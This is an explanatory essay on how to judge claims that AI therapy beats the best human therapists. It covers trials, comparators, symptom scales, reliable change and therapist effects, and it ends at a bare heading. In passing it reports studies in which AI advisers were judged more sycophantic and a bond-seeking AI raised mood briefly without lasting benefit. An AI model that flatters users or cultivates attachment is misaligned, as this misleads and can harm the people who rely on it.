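# Can anyone verify that AI outperforms the best human therapists?

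## What "better than the best therapists" could mean

In March 2026 Limbic, a company that builds AI software for mental health care, announced that AI can "reach and exceed the highest levels of therapeutic performance". *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) bases that claim mainly on clinicians' scores for transcripts of therapy sessions. Whether such scores can support the claim depends on what "therapeutic performance" means and whose performance counts as the highest.

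### Psychotherapy, emotional support and chatbots

Psychotherapy, or talk therapy, is the treatment of psychological problems through conversation, usually between one patient and one licensed professional. The American Psychological Association's *Recognition of Psychotherapy Effectiveness* (2014), a policy its council approved in 2012, defines it as the informed and intentional use of clinical methods and ways of relating to a person, both derived from established psychological principles, to help people change their behaviour, thoughts or emotions in directions they want. A therapist therefore uses a method to work towards a goal, and can explain why one exercise comes before another.

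Emotional support is the comfort, attention and reassurance that a friend, a sister or a helpline volunteer gives. It requires no diagnosis or plan, and it succeeds if the person feels less alone that evening. Therapy and emotional support overlap. *Psychotherapies*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), includes supportive counselling among the elements of therapy, and describes it as talking through troubling issues and receiving emotional support. Good therapists give support, but giving good support does not by itself treat a disorder. A chatbot could be a better listener than any human and still be unable to treat panic disorder.

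The best-studied kind of psychotherapy is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The therapist helps the patient notice automatic thoughts that are inaccurate or harmful, question them, and change the behaviour that goes with them. For example, a man might eat lunch alone because he is convinced that his colleagues despise him, and so never find out whether he is wrong. A CBT therapist might ask him to write down what he expects to happen if he joins them, then join them, then compare what happened with what he wrote. CBT's recognisable structure makes it easier to turn into software, and easier to score, than most therapies.

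People now take both kinds of need to chatbots. Many use general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for counselling. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* contrasts these with products marketed for mental health support, such as Woebot and Replika. Purpose-built systems also vary. The Flourish app, which *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested in a six-week randomised trial with US college students, offers short check-ins with a chatbot named Sunnie and suggests wellbeing exercises. This is closer to coaching than to treating a disorder, which is what Limbic's product aims to do.

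Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend on who asks and how. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that only about half of US adults use chatbots, so the 10% amounts to roughly a fifth of users. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share of all adults under 30 at one in five. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found a similar share among US adolescents and young adults, 19.2% of whom (about 8.2 million people) had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 63.3% had told nobody. The Washington Times (2026) gives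 the age range as 12 to 21 and the previous year's figure as 13.1%.

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects much higher survey estimates, from 24% to 47% in general adult samples. The samples differ, and "mental health purposes" is broader than "emotional support or advice", so the Pew figure is probably safer for the US population. Any of these figures would mean millions of users. In a *Lancet Psychiatry* article summarised in Sentio's *New Publication in The Lancet Psychiatry*, Tony Rousmaniere, Simon Goldberg and John Torous call these systems' role "quasi-clinical" and complain that researchers evaluate them by inconsistent methods.

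### Trials, comparators and effect sizes

People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better some weeks later whatever they did. A drop in symptoms after ten weeks with a chatbot or a therapist is therefore weak evidence that the treatment worked. Researchers deal with this by running randomised trials, in which chance decides whether each patient gets the treatment or something else. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If they end up further apart than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

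The "something else" is the comparator. It may be a waiting list, the usual care that patients would get anyway, another treatment, or a human therapist. Researchers express the result as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of comparator group} - \text{average of treated group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

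The subtraction runs in this order when a high score means worse symptoms, so that a positive *d* favours the treatment.

Suppose patients who use an AI therapist finish with an average score of 10 on a depression questionnaire and a standard deviation of 5. These figures are invented but realistic in size.

| Comparator | Its average at the end | *d* for the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting list | 14 | (14 − 10) / 5 = 0.8 |
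| Usual care | 12 | (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4 |
| Human therapist | 10 | (10 − 10) / 5 = 0 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means that the average patient treated by the AI ends up better off than about 79% of the people on the waiting list. A press release could truthfully report that. It could also truthfully report, based on the same patients' scores, that the AI was no better than a therapist.

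Real trials show the same dependence. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 333 randomised trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy had an effect of 0.95 against a waiting list and 0.63 against usual care, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples. Most of the gap seems to come from the control groups. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and people in usual care by 0.64, and there was little sign that the therapy patients did better in one set of trials than in the other.

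Effect sizes from separate trials therefore can't show whether an AI does better than therapists. To learn that, researchers have to assign similar patients at random to one or the other. Suppose a chatbot beats a waiting list by 0.8. That is higher than the 0.63 for human-supported therapy and lower than the 0.95. But the 0.63 was measured against a different comparator, and even the 0.95 comes from different patients, recruited in different ways by different teams. The human benchmark is also uncertain. When Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to be published more often, their overall estimate fell from 0.77 to 0.43.

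### Better than whom

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can) ranks AI systems against skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds as the 50th percentile for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert", the 99th for "Virtuoso", and above every human for "Superhuman". Applied to therapy, with "better than nothing" added at the bottom, the scale separates claims that a phrase like "outperforms therapists" does not distinguish.

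The easiest claim to show is that AI is better than nothing, since a trial against a waiting list is enough, but the result still matters. *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, 2026) cites a survey of 2,000 people in wartime Ukraine in which 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist and 2.8% had turned to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for psychological support. For someone with no therapist within reach, the relevant comparison is with no treatment, not with a master clinician.

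Showing that an AI is better than the average therapist requires a trial against ordinary therapists working as they normally do. A trial doesn't show this if the AI is compared with trainees, or with experienced clinicians who normally work face to face but have to type into a chat window.

Showing that AI is better than the top tenth of therapists is harder still, because someone must first identify them. Therapists differ in how their patients fare, but reliably picking out the best is a research problem of its own. Limbic's announcement compares AI sessions with the top 10% of human therapy *sessions*, which is not the same as comparing them with the top 10% of therapists, since average therapists also have some very good sessions.

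The claim that an AI is better than every therapist covers people whom no trial will ever recruit. If researchers pick twenty therapists at random, the chance that at least one is in the top 1% of the profession is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. An AI that beat all twenty would most likely not have been compared with anyone of that rank. Evidence for this claim has to come from a statistical model of how therapists vary, or from a deliberate search for exceptional ones.

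"Superhuman performance" here means better results than those of the best human therapists, on a stated measure and for stated patients. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that DeepMind's scale doesn't specify clearly enough how percentiles map to levels. This matters in therapy because the 90th percentile is a different standard for all licensed therapists, for CBT specialists, and for those who treat suicidal teenagers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the scale, concedes that existing attempts to measure AI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

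### Better at what

Even after we choose which therapists to compare an AI with, "better" may mean at least four things. The AI may reduce symptoms more, so that patients report less dread or sleep through the night. It may also improve their lives more. NIMH treats daily functioning and quality of life as goals separate from symptom relief, and the American Psychological Association adds fewer future episodes and healthier choices, which nobody can observe at the end of a ten-week course. Experts may judge that the AI conducts a session more skilfully. Finally, users may be more satisfied with it.

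These probably go together to some extent, since patients who dislike their therapist stop coming and then get no treatment. But the link is weak enough that each needs its own evidence. By Limbic's own account, clinicians rated the AI above human therapists, while users' scores for the two were statistically indistinguishable, so the size of the AI's advantage depends on who does the rating.

An AI can also please people at first without helping them in the long run. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a personal bond with its users to AI that avoided one, and tracked people's moods before and after each conversation for a month. The bond-seeking version lifted mood by about 2.5 percentage points more. That lift shrank over successive sessions, and there was no benefit to longer-term psychosocial health.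 In a survey taken after the first conversation, the bond-seeking version would have looked like the better companion.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points the same way. In this experiment, people discussed a donation with an AI or another person, or decided without advice. Participants judged the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, meaning readier to agree and flatter. Their donations did not differ, which shows that people can find an adviser convincing and still act as they would have without the advice. Giving to charity is very different from recovering from depression, so this result can't show that AI therapy fails to change behaviour. The same caution applies to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, in which 91.7% of the young Americans who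 used chatbots called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Two thirds chose "somewhat". These users were not randomised, and the question asked for their opinion of the advice.

Skill in the session also does not guarantee that treatment works. Schuster, a psychotherapy researcher, proposes a five-level ranking of AI therapy systems and warns that even a top-level system, technically able to carry out a whole course of treatment, would not automatically be effective.

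If an AI beats the top tenth of therapists on a single measure with the same patients, it also beats the average therapist on that measure. It beats no treatment as well if those therapists do. But doing better on one measure doesn't imply doing better on another, so even session ratings far above the therapists' would not show that the AI reduces symptoms.

### From the patient to the conclusion

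Some AI achievements avoid nearly all of these difficulties. When an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a computer program checks whether every step follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement captures the theorem they had in mind, but they don't need a control group or a ranking of the world's mathematicians to know that the proof is correct. Results in chess and Go are nearly as easy to verify, because the rules determine who won. Schuster notes that such clear feedback allowed AI to make rapid and sometimes superhuman gains in these games, while psychological work depends more on context and is harder to evaluate with stable or objective metrics.

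Even with better metrics, one patient's recovery doesn't show what the therapist contributed, because we can't observe how the same patient would have done without therapy. Estimating that contribution requires comparing groups of patients, and group results take weeks to collect and come with a margin of error. The same is true of painkillers and antidepressants. This makes verification slow and statistical, but not impossible.

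A verdict on AI therapy therefore reaches the public through several steps. Say a patient sleeps four hours a night and has stopped answering her friends' messages. Researchers score her symptoms with a questionnaire, perhaps at 16 before treatment and 9 after it. Part of that change may be measurement error, and if the questionnaire has no item about friends, the score won't reflect the unanswered messages. The researchers then average her score with other patients' scores and compare the result with that of another group, whose makeup can halve or double the effect. Finally, someone puts the comparison into words, and may claim a benefit the researchers didn't measure or superiority over a rival they didn't test.

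Later steps in an evaluation can't correct an earlier error. If a questionnaire misses what matters to the patient, even a large and careful trial built on it will give a precise measure only of questionnaire scores. Expert ratings of transcripts describe what happened in the session, so outcomes such as whether a patient sleeps better have to be measured separately.

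## How distress and recovery are turned into numbers

Trials of talking therapy mostly judge patients' progress by asking them questions and adding up points for their answers. No blood test or brain scan can yet measure progress in treating depression. When someone reports that an AI treats depression as well as a therapist does, the evidence is usually an average score on a questionnaire that takes a few minutes to fill in.

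### Five common measures

| Measure | What it covers | Who scores it | Range | Usual cut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression, past two weeks | Patient | 0–27 | 10 |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety, past two weeks | Patient | 0–21 | 8 in England's health service, often 10 elsewhere |
| OQ-45 | Symptoms, relationships, and coping at work or school, past week | Patient | 0–180 | About 64 |
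| CORE-OM | Wellbeing, problems, functioning and risk, past week | Patient | 0–40 | 10 |
| Hamilton scale | 17 signs and symptoms of depression, past week | Clinician or trained interviewer | 0–52 | 7 or less counts as remission |

On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), patients mark how often each symptom has bothered them, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". The symptoms include low mood, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of being better off dead. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) reports a test of the scale on 6,000 clinic patients. The researchers set the boundaries for the total score at 5 for mild depression, 10 for moderate, 15 for moderately severe and 20 for severe, partly because doctors would find those numbers easy to remember.

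A scale is reliable if it gives consistent results. Internal consistency is how closely the answers to different questions go together. It is usually measured by alpha, which was 0.89 and 0.86 in the two halves of the PHQ-9 study. For measuring change, test–retest reliability matters more. This is whether patients get the same score when they answer again before their condition has changed. When a mental health professional repeated the PHQ-9 questions by telephone within 48 hours, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With a two-week gap, *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder* found a correlation of only 0.737 among 54 psychiatric patients, though some may have got better or worse in between.

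The cut-off of 10 is a screening threshold, so reaching it doesn't establish a diagnosis. Among 580 patients who were also interviewed in Kroenke and colleagues' study, 88% of those with major depression scored 10 or more. But few of the 580 were depressed, and of the 103 who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. A chatbot trial that recruits people online by PHQ-9 score alone may therefore include many participants who don't have the condition the chatbot is meant to treat. The best cut-off also varies between populations. *Psychiatric health of Icelandic adults 40 years or older* used 12 because Icelandic validation studies had supported a cut-off of 11 or 12.

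The GAD-7 works in the same way, but its developers designed it for one condition, generalised anxiety disorder, in which people worry persistently about many things. Services now use it for other anxiety disorders too, and NHS Talking Therapies, England's public programme for anxiety and depression, does so by default. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression manual*, updated in March 2024, lists symptoms the GAD-7 misses, including panic attacks, obsessions, intrusive memories of trauma, and avoidance of social situations. Some people with disabling social anxiety score below the GAD-7 threshold because they avoid nearly everything that would make them anxious. An AI could therefore match a specialist's results on this scale without treating the patient's main problem.

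The OQ-45 (Outcome Questionnaire) and the CORE-OM (Clinical Outcomes in Routine Evaluation – Outcome Measure) are broader. Therapists use them for patients with all kinds of problems, so they are convenient for comparing therapists whose caseloads differ. The OQ-45 has 45 questions and the CORE-OM has 34, and both include questions about getting on with other people. Validation studies generally find retest reliabilities of about 0.8 to 0.9 for the GAD-7, OQ-45 and CORE-OM totals.

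For the Hamilton scale, an interviewer questions the patient and decides on the scores. *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a 2026 paper from a trial of two therapies for depression, gives the scoring of guilt as an example: 0 for none, 1 for self-reproach, 2 for rumination over past errors, 3 for delusions of guilt and 4 for hearing accusing voices. Max Hamilton developed the scale for inpatients with severe depression, and it fits some newer groups badly. People who sign up for a depression app generally know that they are depressed, so the item on whether patients recognise that they are ill was useless in *Feasibility, Acceptability, and Preliminary Efficacy of a Smartphone App–Led Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, where every participant scored 0 on it at every assessment, with a single exception.

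*Screening and Assessment for Psychological Distress among Burn Survivors* cites a meta-analysis that put agreement between Hamilton interviewers at 0.94, with retest figures from 0.65 to 0.98. However, Fried, Flake and Robinaugh (2022), in *Revisiting the theoretical and methodological foundations of depression measurement*, point out that very high agreement usually comes from studies in which the raters did not interview the patient separately. If both raters watch the same recording, their scores can't differ because of the questions asked or what the patient chose to say.

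### How much change is real change

Any score mixes the patient's actual distress with error, such as a hasty tick or the after-effects of one bad night. Reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, and the remaining share, 1 − *r*, is error. Statisticians measure variation by the square of the standard deviation (SD), so the typical error in a single score is

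$$SE = SD \times \sqrt{1 - r}$$

A change score contains error from two measurements. If the two errors are independent, their squares add up, and the typical error in the difference is

$$S_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + SE^2} = SD \times \sqrt{2(1 - r)}$$

The reliable change index is the patient's change in score divided by this number. If the patient hadn't really changed and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the index would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. In *Clinical Significance*, Jacobson and Truax (1991) therefore treated an index outside that range as a sign of real change, for better or worse.

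If the PHQ-9 has an SD of 6 and a reliability of 0.85, the typical error in a change score is 6 × √0.30, or about 3.29 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 6.4. Since PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, a patient has to improve by at least 7 points for the change to count as reliable. NHS England uses a threshold of 6 for the PHQ-9 and 4 for the GAD-7. A patient who goes from 15 to 9 on the PHQ-9 has therefore reliably improved by NHS England's threshold, but not by this calculation. The patient with the unanswered messages, who went from 16 to 9, meets both thresholds.

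The threshold depends heavily on the SD and reliability used to calculate it. *Web-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression in People With Diabetes Mellitus* used an SD of 5.34 and a reliability of 0.84, which gives a threshold of 5.9 points. With an SD of 6 and the two-week reliability of 0.737, the threshold would be 8.5, and the patient who went from 16 to 9 would no longer meet it. *A Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Internet-Delivered Intervention for Depressive Symptoms* used a threshold of 3.97. If one company reports that 60% of its users reliably improved and another reports 45%, the first thing to check is whether both used the same threshold.

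These thresholds apply to individuals. Errors largely cancel out in group averages, so a trial with 300 patients in each group can detect a difference of about 1 point on the PHQ-9. A difference that small may still be too small to matter. Jacobson and Truax gave the example of an obesity treatment that takes off two pounds. If results varied little between patients, the effect size could be large even though the patients were still obese.

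### Recovery, and how the choice of rule can reverse a result

A patient can improve reliably and still be very ill, so Jacobson and Truax also required the patient's final score to pass a cutoff, and they suggested three ways to set it. In their example, which uses an invented scale where higher scores are better, patients average 40 and healthy people 60, with an SD of 7.5 in both groups. The cutoff could be two SDs above the patient average (55), two SDs below the healthy average (45), or halfway between the two averages (50). Their imaginary patient finished at 47.5, which counts as recovery only if the cutoff is 45.

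In NHS Talking Therapies, patients count as recovered if they start above the cut-off for depression or anxiety and finish below both cut-offs. They "reliably recover" if their scores also improve by more than the measurement error. NHS England added the second condition because some patients cross the cut-off with minimal improvement, for example from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact Therapy Service Delivery* also criticises using a cut-off alone because it takes no account of measurement error.

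How outcomes are scored can decide whether an AI beats a therapist. Suppose each treats ten patients who start at 12 on the PHQ-9. All ten of the AI's patients finish at 9. Five of the therapist's patients finish at 4, and five stay at 12.

| Criterion | AI | Therapist | Better result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished below 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | AI |
| Improved by at least 6 points | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Therapist |
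| Average final score | 9 | 8 | Therapist, slightly |

I deliberately made these patients' pattern extreme, but milder versions would mislead in the same direction. An app that helps many people a little will show a high recovery rate if its users start just above the cut-off. NHS England warns its services against raising their figures by concentrating on patients with less severe symptoms, or by discharging people as soon as they cross the cut-off.

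### Scores that fall without any help from the treatment

Even a reliable change may have nothing to do with the treatment. One reason is regression to the mean: some of the high scores that bring people into a trial are high partly by chance. On the next measurement the luck is different and the average drops. Jacobson and Truax give a formula for estimating a person's true score, which multiplies the observed score by *r* and adds the group average multiplied by 1 − *r*. If visitors to a website average 10 on the PHQ-9 and *r* is 0.85, our best guess for someone who scores 18 is

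$$0.85 \times 18 + 0.15 \times 10 = 16.8$$

So we should expect the score to drop by about 1.2 points if that visitor simply fills in the form again. Over ten weeks the drop would probably be larger, because mood itself varies, in addition to the measurement error. If scores ten weeks apart correlated at only 0.5, the expected score would be 14.

In natural recovery, by contrast, the person was as depressed as the score suggested and got better anyway, perhaps because the episode ran its course or they found a new job. The trial with the 3.97-point threshold, which tested a culturally adapted online CBT programme, shows how much improvement the two processes can produce together. Of the people on the waiting list who gave final scores, 32% reliably improved, compared with 76% in the treated group. Without the waiting list, the developers could have credited the programme with the full 76%.

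A randomised comparison deals with both problems, but a company that publishes only its users' scores before and after can't rule them out, even if it applies the reliable change index. The index excludes measurement error as an explanation for one patient's improvement, but not other causes, such as a holiday.

### Problems that remain in a randomised trial

Randomisation can't make up for missing final scores. NHS England reports that patients without them tend to have improved less, so a service that leaves these patients out overestimates its success. Its clinics now measure symptoms at every session, so they have a last available score for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment. They count the few with missing final scores as not recovered. Missing scores matter a lot for software because people can leave an app without telling anyone. If 100 people start, 50 give final scores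 and 35 of those have recovered, the recovery rate is 70% of those measured but may be as low as 35% of those who started. The 76% in the online CBT trial above represents 16 of about 21 people and excludes participants who gave no follow-up scores.

Patients' understanding of the questions may also change during treatment. A woman who has always lived with exhaustion may not report it as a problem until a therapist points out that it isn't normal. Her score then rises although she feels no worse. Fried and colleagues note that statistical tests in many studies, though not all, have found that depression scales don't measure quite the same thing at the end of treatment as at the start. In their example, a group's average on the Beck Depression Inventory, another common questionnaire, falls from 20 to 10, which is hard to interpret if the meaning of the score has changed. Comparing two treatments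 removes this problem only if both change patients' understanding in the same way. A chatbot that keeps telling users their feelings are normal might lower their scores partly by changing which feelings they think worth reporting.

The PHQ-9 also leaves little room for improvement in patients who start with low scores, because nobody can score below 0. In the original study, 73% of patients without a depressive disorder scored between 0 and 4, and their average score was 3.3. A mildly depressed patient who goes from 7 to 3 is now about as well as the typical non-depressed patient in that study, but the NHS wouldn't count her improvement as reliable because it is less than six points. Someone who starts at 5 can't reliably improve at all. Health services that offer mindfulness-based therapy to people who are currently well routinely face this problem, and *The Effectiveness of Mindfulness-Based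 Cognitive Therapy (MBCT) in Real-World Healthcare Services* addresses it with a separate category, "sustained recovery", for patients who start below the cut-off and stay there.

Floor effects make superhuman performance particularly hard to show. If competent therapists already bring mildly ill patients down to a score of about 3, an AI can beat them by at most about three points, and only if its patients report fewer symptoms than healthy people do. A tie in such a group is weak evidence that the AI and the therapists are equally good, because the scale may leave too little room for a difference to appear. Patients who start at 20 and whom good therapists typically bring down to 10 would leave plenty of room, but a mistake by an untested AI would also be most dangerous for them.

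Finally, patients usually know whether a person or software treated them. Drug trials can use a dummy pill to hide which treatment patients received, but therapy has no easy equivalent. Patients who expected the AI to help may report more improvement, and those who hoped for a human may report less. Some may also exaggerate their progress to please a therapist they like, which would favour the human. I know of no good reason to assume that these biases cancel out.

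Using an independent Hamilton interviewer who doesn't know which treatment a patient received removes bias from the interviewer's expectations, but the patient's expectations still affect the answers. Interviewers also make their own judgements. Fried and colleagues describe a single parent who sleeps badly because of a newborn baby. The parent may report a sleep problem on a questionnaire, while a clinician may decide that it isn't a symptom of depression. Fried and colleagues also report that studies with observer ratings find larger benefits from depression treatment than studies with self-reports. An AI's result on the Hamilton scale may therefore look better than a therapist's result on the PHQ-9 even if their patients did equally well.

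### Depression scales measure somewhat different things

Switching between two questionnaires can matter as much as switching between a questionnaire and an interview. In *The 52 symptoms of major depression* (2017), Eiko Fried compared seven common depression scales and counted 52 different symptoms. Only 12% appeared in all seven scales, and 40% appeared in just one. Fried measured the overlap between two scales by dividing the number of symptoms they share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical content.

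The measured overlap depends partly on how finely researchers sort the symptoms. In *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires*, Böke, Hacker and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the items of the same seven scales into a shorter list of symptoms. They found a higher overlap, 0.574, but the scales were still far from interchangeable. Patients' scores also differ between scales. In the psychiatric hospital study, scores on the PHQ-9 and the Hamilton scale shared about 37% of their variation.

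The CES-D, a depression scale designed for surveys of the general population, includes questions about loneliness and about other people being unfriendly, which the PHQ-9 does not. A companion chatbot that made people feel much less lonely but did nothing for their sleep, appetite or energy might therefore beat a therapist on the CES-D and lose on the PHQ-9. Both results could truthfully be reported as comparisons of AI with a therapist for depression.

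A total score also hides which symptoms changed. On the PHQ-9, a patient's score improves by three points whether they stop having daily trouble sleeping or daily thoughts of being better off dead. Fried and colleagues cite an analysis of 3,703 patients with major depression that found more than 1,000 different combinations of symptoms. Two treatments with the same average effect could therefore be helping different people with different problems.

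### What counts as getting better

Better questionnaires wouldn't settle what we want from therapy. Jacobson and Truax wrote in 1991 that there was "little consensus in the field" about the standards for judging therapy. They listed several, including removing the original problem, reaching normal functioning, and changing enough for friends and relatives to notice. AI has revived the argument. In *"Can AI Replace My Therapist?" Is the Wrong Question*, Martin (2026) sees AI's arrival as a chance to reconsider what counts as good psychological help.

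The case for symptom scales is strong and mainly practical. They are cheap and quick, patients can complete them every week, and thousands of studies have used them, so a new treatment's results can at least be compared with older ones. Their questions are fixed in advance, which makes it harder to redefine success after seeing the data. Symptoms also matter for their own sake, since being unable to sleep or enjoy anything is much of what makes depression terrible. Scores are also linked to the rest of a patient's life. Kroenke and colleagues found that patients with higher PHQ-9 scores had more days of disability and worse functioning on all six scales of a general health survey.

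But symptom scores are only loosely connected to functioning. The PHQ-9 correlated at 0.52 with social functioning and 0.43 with functioning at work and in other daily roles. Squaring these figures gives shared variation of about 27% and 18%. NHS England has patients complete a separate scale on how far their problems interfere with work, home, leisure and relationships. It advises that treatment may need to continue if this interference remains once symptom scores are low. An AI that helps a man feel calmer about never leaving the house might do better on the GAD-7 than a therapist who gets him out to work, frightened at first, but worse on functioning.

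Symptom lists can also leave out part of the suffering. Fried and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 patients, carers and health professionals from 52 countries, who commonly named mental pain as an important feature of depression, but the common scales don't include it. Psychodynamic therapists work on long-standing patterns of feeling and relating to others. Constantino, Boswell and colleagues (2017), in *Who Works for Whom and Why?*, note that from this perspective it may be important to measure changes in how the personality is organised or in how people defend themselves against painful feelings. They knew of no research on whether some therapists are better than others at producing such changes. Even among the outcomes that researchers do measure, therapists who do well on depression can do poorly on others, so the choice of scale affects which therapists the AI has to outperform.

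Symptom scores could mislead most about AI when relationships are involved. In *Therapy Has a Relationship Problem*, Rosmarin (2026) argues that human therapists already treat ordinary conflict as a sign of dysfunction too readily, which leaves people with fewer meaningful connections. Rosmarin, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, recalls directly recommending divorce only once in more than 20 years of practice. This is a clinician's opinion, not a measured effect, but the same concern applies to AI. Cutting off a difficult sister might lower someone's distress during a ten-week trial but look like a mistake years later. The same might be true of talking to a chatbot every evening instead of calling friends, even if the chatbot reliably cheers its user up.

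Some people who seek therapy may not have a disorder to recover from. Harvey Lieberman, a clinical psychologist with more than 50 years of experience, argues in The Straits Times' *Not everyone should be in therapy* (2026) that many come because of loneliness, conflicts at work or lack of money. For them, a lower PHQ-9 score is an odd goal. Wellbeing questions, like those in the CORE-OM, fit a little better and are more informative for people with few symptoms, but talking to a human or an AI doesn't solve a lack of money.

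To get around this problem, researchers can let patients name their own goals at the start and rate their progress towards them. The man who eats lunch alone might aim to eat with his colleagues twice a week. I like this approach because it measures what the patient came for. But it is bad for comparisons, since a therapist or an AI can score well by encouraging modest goals. Researchers would have to record the goals before anyone knew whether each patient would get the AI or the therapist, and patients whose goals changed during therapy would still be a problem.

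In *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, Fried and Nesse recommend using several depression scales and trusting a conclusion only if it holds across them. Researchers could do the same with measures of functioning and relationships, which would make a claim of superiority much more convincing if they said beforehand which results would count. Otherwise, using more measures gives them more chances to find a favorable result by luck. With five unrelated measures and no real difference between the AI and the therapists, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

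## How much therapists differ, and whether the best can be identified

*A systematic review of therapist effects* (Johns, Barkham and colleagues, 2019) traces research on how much therapists differ, and how good the best are, to a 1974 study in which Ricks followed up disturbed adolescents who had seen one of two therapists. Four of the first therapist's 15 patients developed schizophrenia as adults, compared with 11 of the second's 13. The adolescents called the first therapist "supershrink". The second had become depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed patients.

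A gap that wide is unlikely to be luck, but the two caseloads may have differed from the start, and two therapists are too few to show how much therapists vary in general. In 2003 John Okiishi and colleagues published a much larger comparison, based on 1,841 clients of a university counselling centre. Jarrett (2004), in *Introducing the Super Shrink*, reports that clients of the top three therapists could expect to feel dramatically better after a few weeks, while clients of the bottom three could expect to feel the same, or possibly worse, after three times as much treatment.

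Picking out the top and bottom three therapists after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, though. If 56 equally good therapists (the number Jarrett gives) each saw 33 clients, the top three would typically average about two thirds of a standard deviation ahead of the bottom three by luck alone. Lutz, Leon and colleagues put the number of therapists at 91 in *Therapist Effects in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, which would mean fewer clients each and an even larger gap from luck.

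### Separating therapists from luck

The therapist effect is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that goes with which therapist they saw. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$ICC = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_P^2}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance (the SD squared) between therapists, and $\sigma_P^2$ is the variance between patients of the same therapist. The ICC would be 0 if all therapists were equally good and 1 if a patient's result depended only on the therapist.

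To estimate the two variances, researchers use a multilevel model, so called because it has patients on one level and therapists on another. In its simplest form, the final score of patient *i*, who saw therapist *j*, is

$$Y_{ij} = a + bX_{ij} + u_j + e_{ij}$$

$X_{ij}$ is the patient's score before treatment, so $a + bX_{ij}$ is the final score we would expect with an average therapist. $u_j$ is how far therapist *j*'s patients depart from that score on average. Everything else goes into $e_{ij}$, including measurement error, a new job, and how treatable the patient was. The variance of the $u_j$ is $\sigma_T^2$, and the variance of the $e_{ij}$ is $\sigma_P^2$.

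The model can separate differences between therapists from luck because luck averages out at a known rate. If scores have a variance of 100 among patients of the same therapist, and each therapist sees 10 patients, the averages of equally good therapists would have a variance of 100 / 10 = 10. If the actual averages have a variance of 15, the extra 5 must come from the therapists or from something associated with them, such as the kind of patients they get. The ICC is then 5 / (100 + 5), or about 5%. Real software uses the same principle but handles unequal caseloads and estimates everything at once.

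Wampold and Brown, in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, applied such a model to 6,146 patients of 581 therapists in a US managed care network. The outcome was a 30-item version of the OQ-45. Before they adjusted for patients' first scores, the therapist variance was 24.53 and the patient variance 288.59, which gives an ICC of 7.8%. Some of the variation between therapists arose because some saw more distressed patients. After the adjustment, the variances fell to 8.47 and 149.76, and the ICC to 5.4%.

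The model also treats therapists as a sample from a larger population, which matters for any trial meant to support conclusions about therapists in general. In *Implications of Therapist Effects for the Design and Analysis of Comparative Studies* (1991), Crits-Christoph and Mintz simulated trials of equally good treatments, then analysed them ignoring which therapist had treated each patient. When therapists accounted for 15% of the variance and saw eight patients each, 23% of these trials found a "significant" difference between the treatments, instead of the expected 5%. A treatment could win because it happened to have the better therapists. Of 140 real comparisons they examined, 26 had only one therapist, or only one per treatment, so nobody could have separated the therapist's effect from the treatment's. A trial that compares an AI's patients with those of one or two clinicians has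 the same problem.

### Estimates from about 1% to 9%

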